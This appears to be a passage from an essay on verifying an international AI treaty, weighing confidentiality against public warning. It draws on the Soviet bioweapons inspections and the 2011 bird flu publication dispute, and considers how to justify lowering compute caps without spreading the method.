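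An AI inspectorate would need a similar way to handle secrets. Without one, an American agency might learn of a Chinese run within a week but take months to tell the other parties. But members would have to trust evidence they couldn't fully examine. China would hardly accept a secret American file as proof against itself, so the inspectorate would do better to use intelligence to decide where to look and rely on what its own inspectors found.

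Publicity can also do harm when the accusation is true. In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that news of one violation can convince other states that cheating is common and lead them to cheat too. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in 1990, partly to avoid damaging relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. This led to visits by inspectors in 1991 but didn't end the programme at once. With AI, a secret warning might let a government stop a training run without losing face. But if the run could finish in days, there would be little time for quiet diplomacy.

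VOA reports that Paul Triolo expects the US-China incident channel to last only if it protects sensitive information well enough. Each side will share less if it thinks the other will publish its reports or use them to find weaknesses.

### Confidentiality against public warning

Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign their draft treaty once those countries understand the risks of AI better, so the coalition has to explain the danger convincingly. But the treaty would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and they concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

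Suppose inspectors found a new method that made a 10^23 FLOP training run as powerful as a 10^24 FLOP run. The members would need to lower the cap, and those affected would want to know why. If the members explained fully, every owner of a small cluster would learn how to get around the old limit. If they gave no explanation, the decision would look arbitrary, and opponents could say the two leading governments had invented a danger to protect their own position.

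Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011, after two laboratories made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended that journals publish the conclusions without the methods. It changed its mind a few months later, after the laboratories revised their papers and officials failed to find a practical way to give the details only to those who needed them. Both papers appeared in 2012.

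The parties to an AI agreement could set up that kind of restricted access beforehand. They could publish the finding that a cap had become too high, but give the method only to a panel of scientists from several countries, including some outside the governing council. The panel could say publicly whether the evidence supported the change. Each added member would make the panel's verdict more credible but also make a leak more likely, and if the method runs on a few hundred chips, a single leak would be enough to let others use it.
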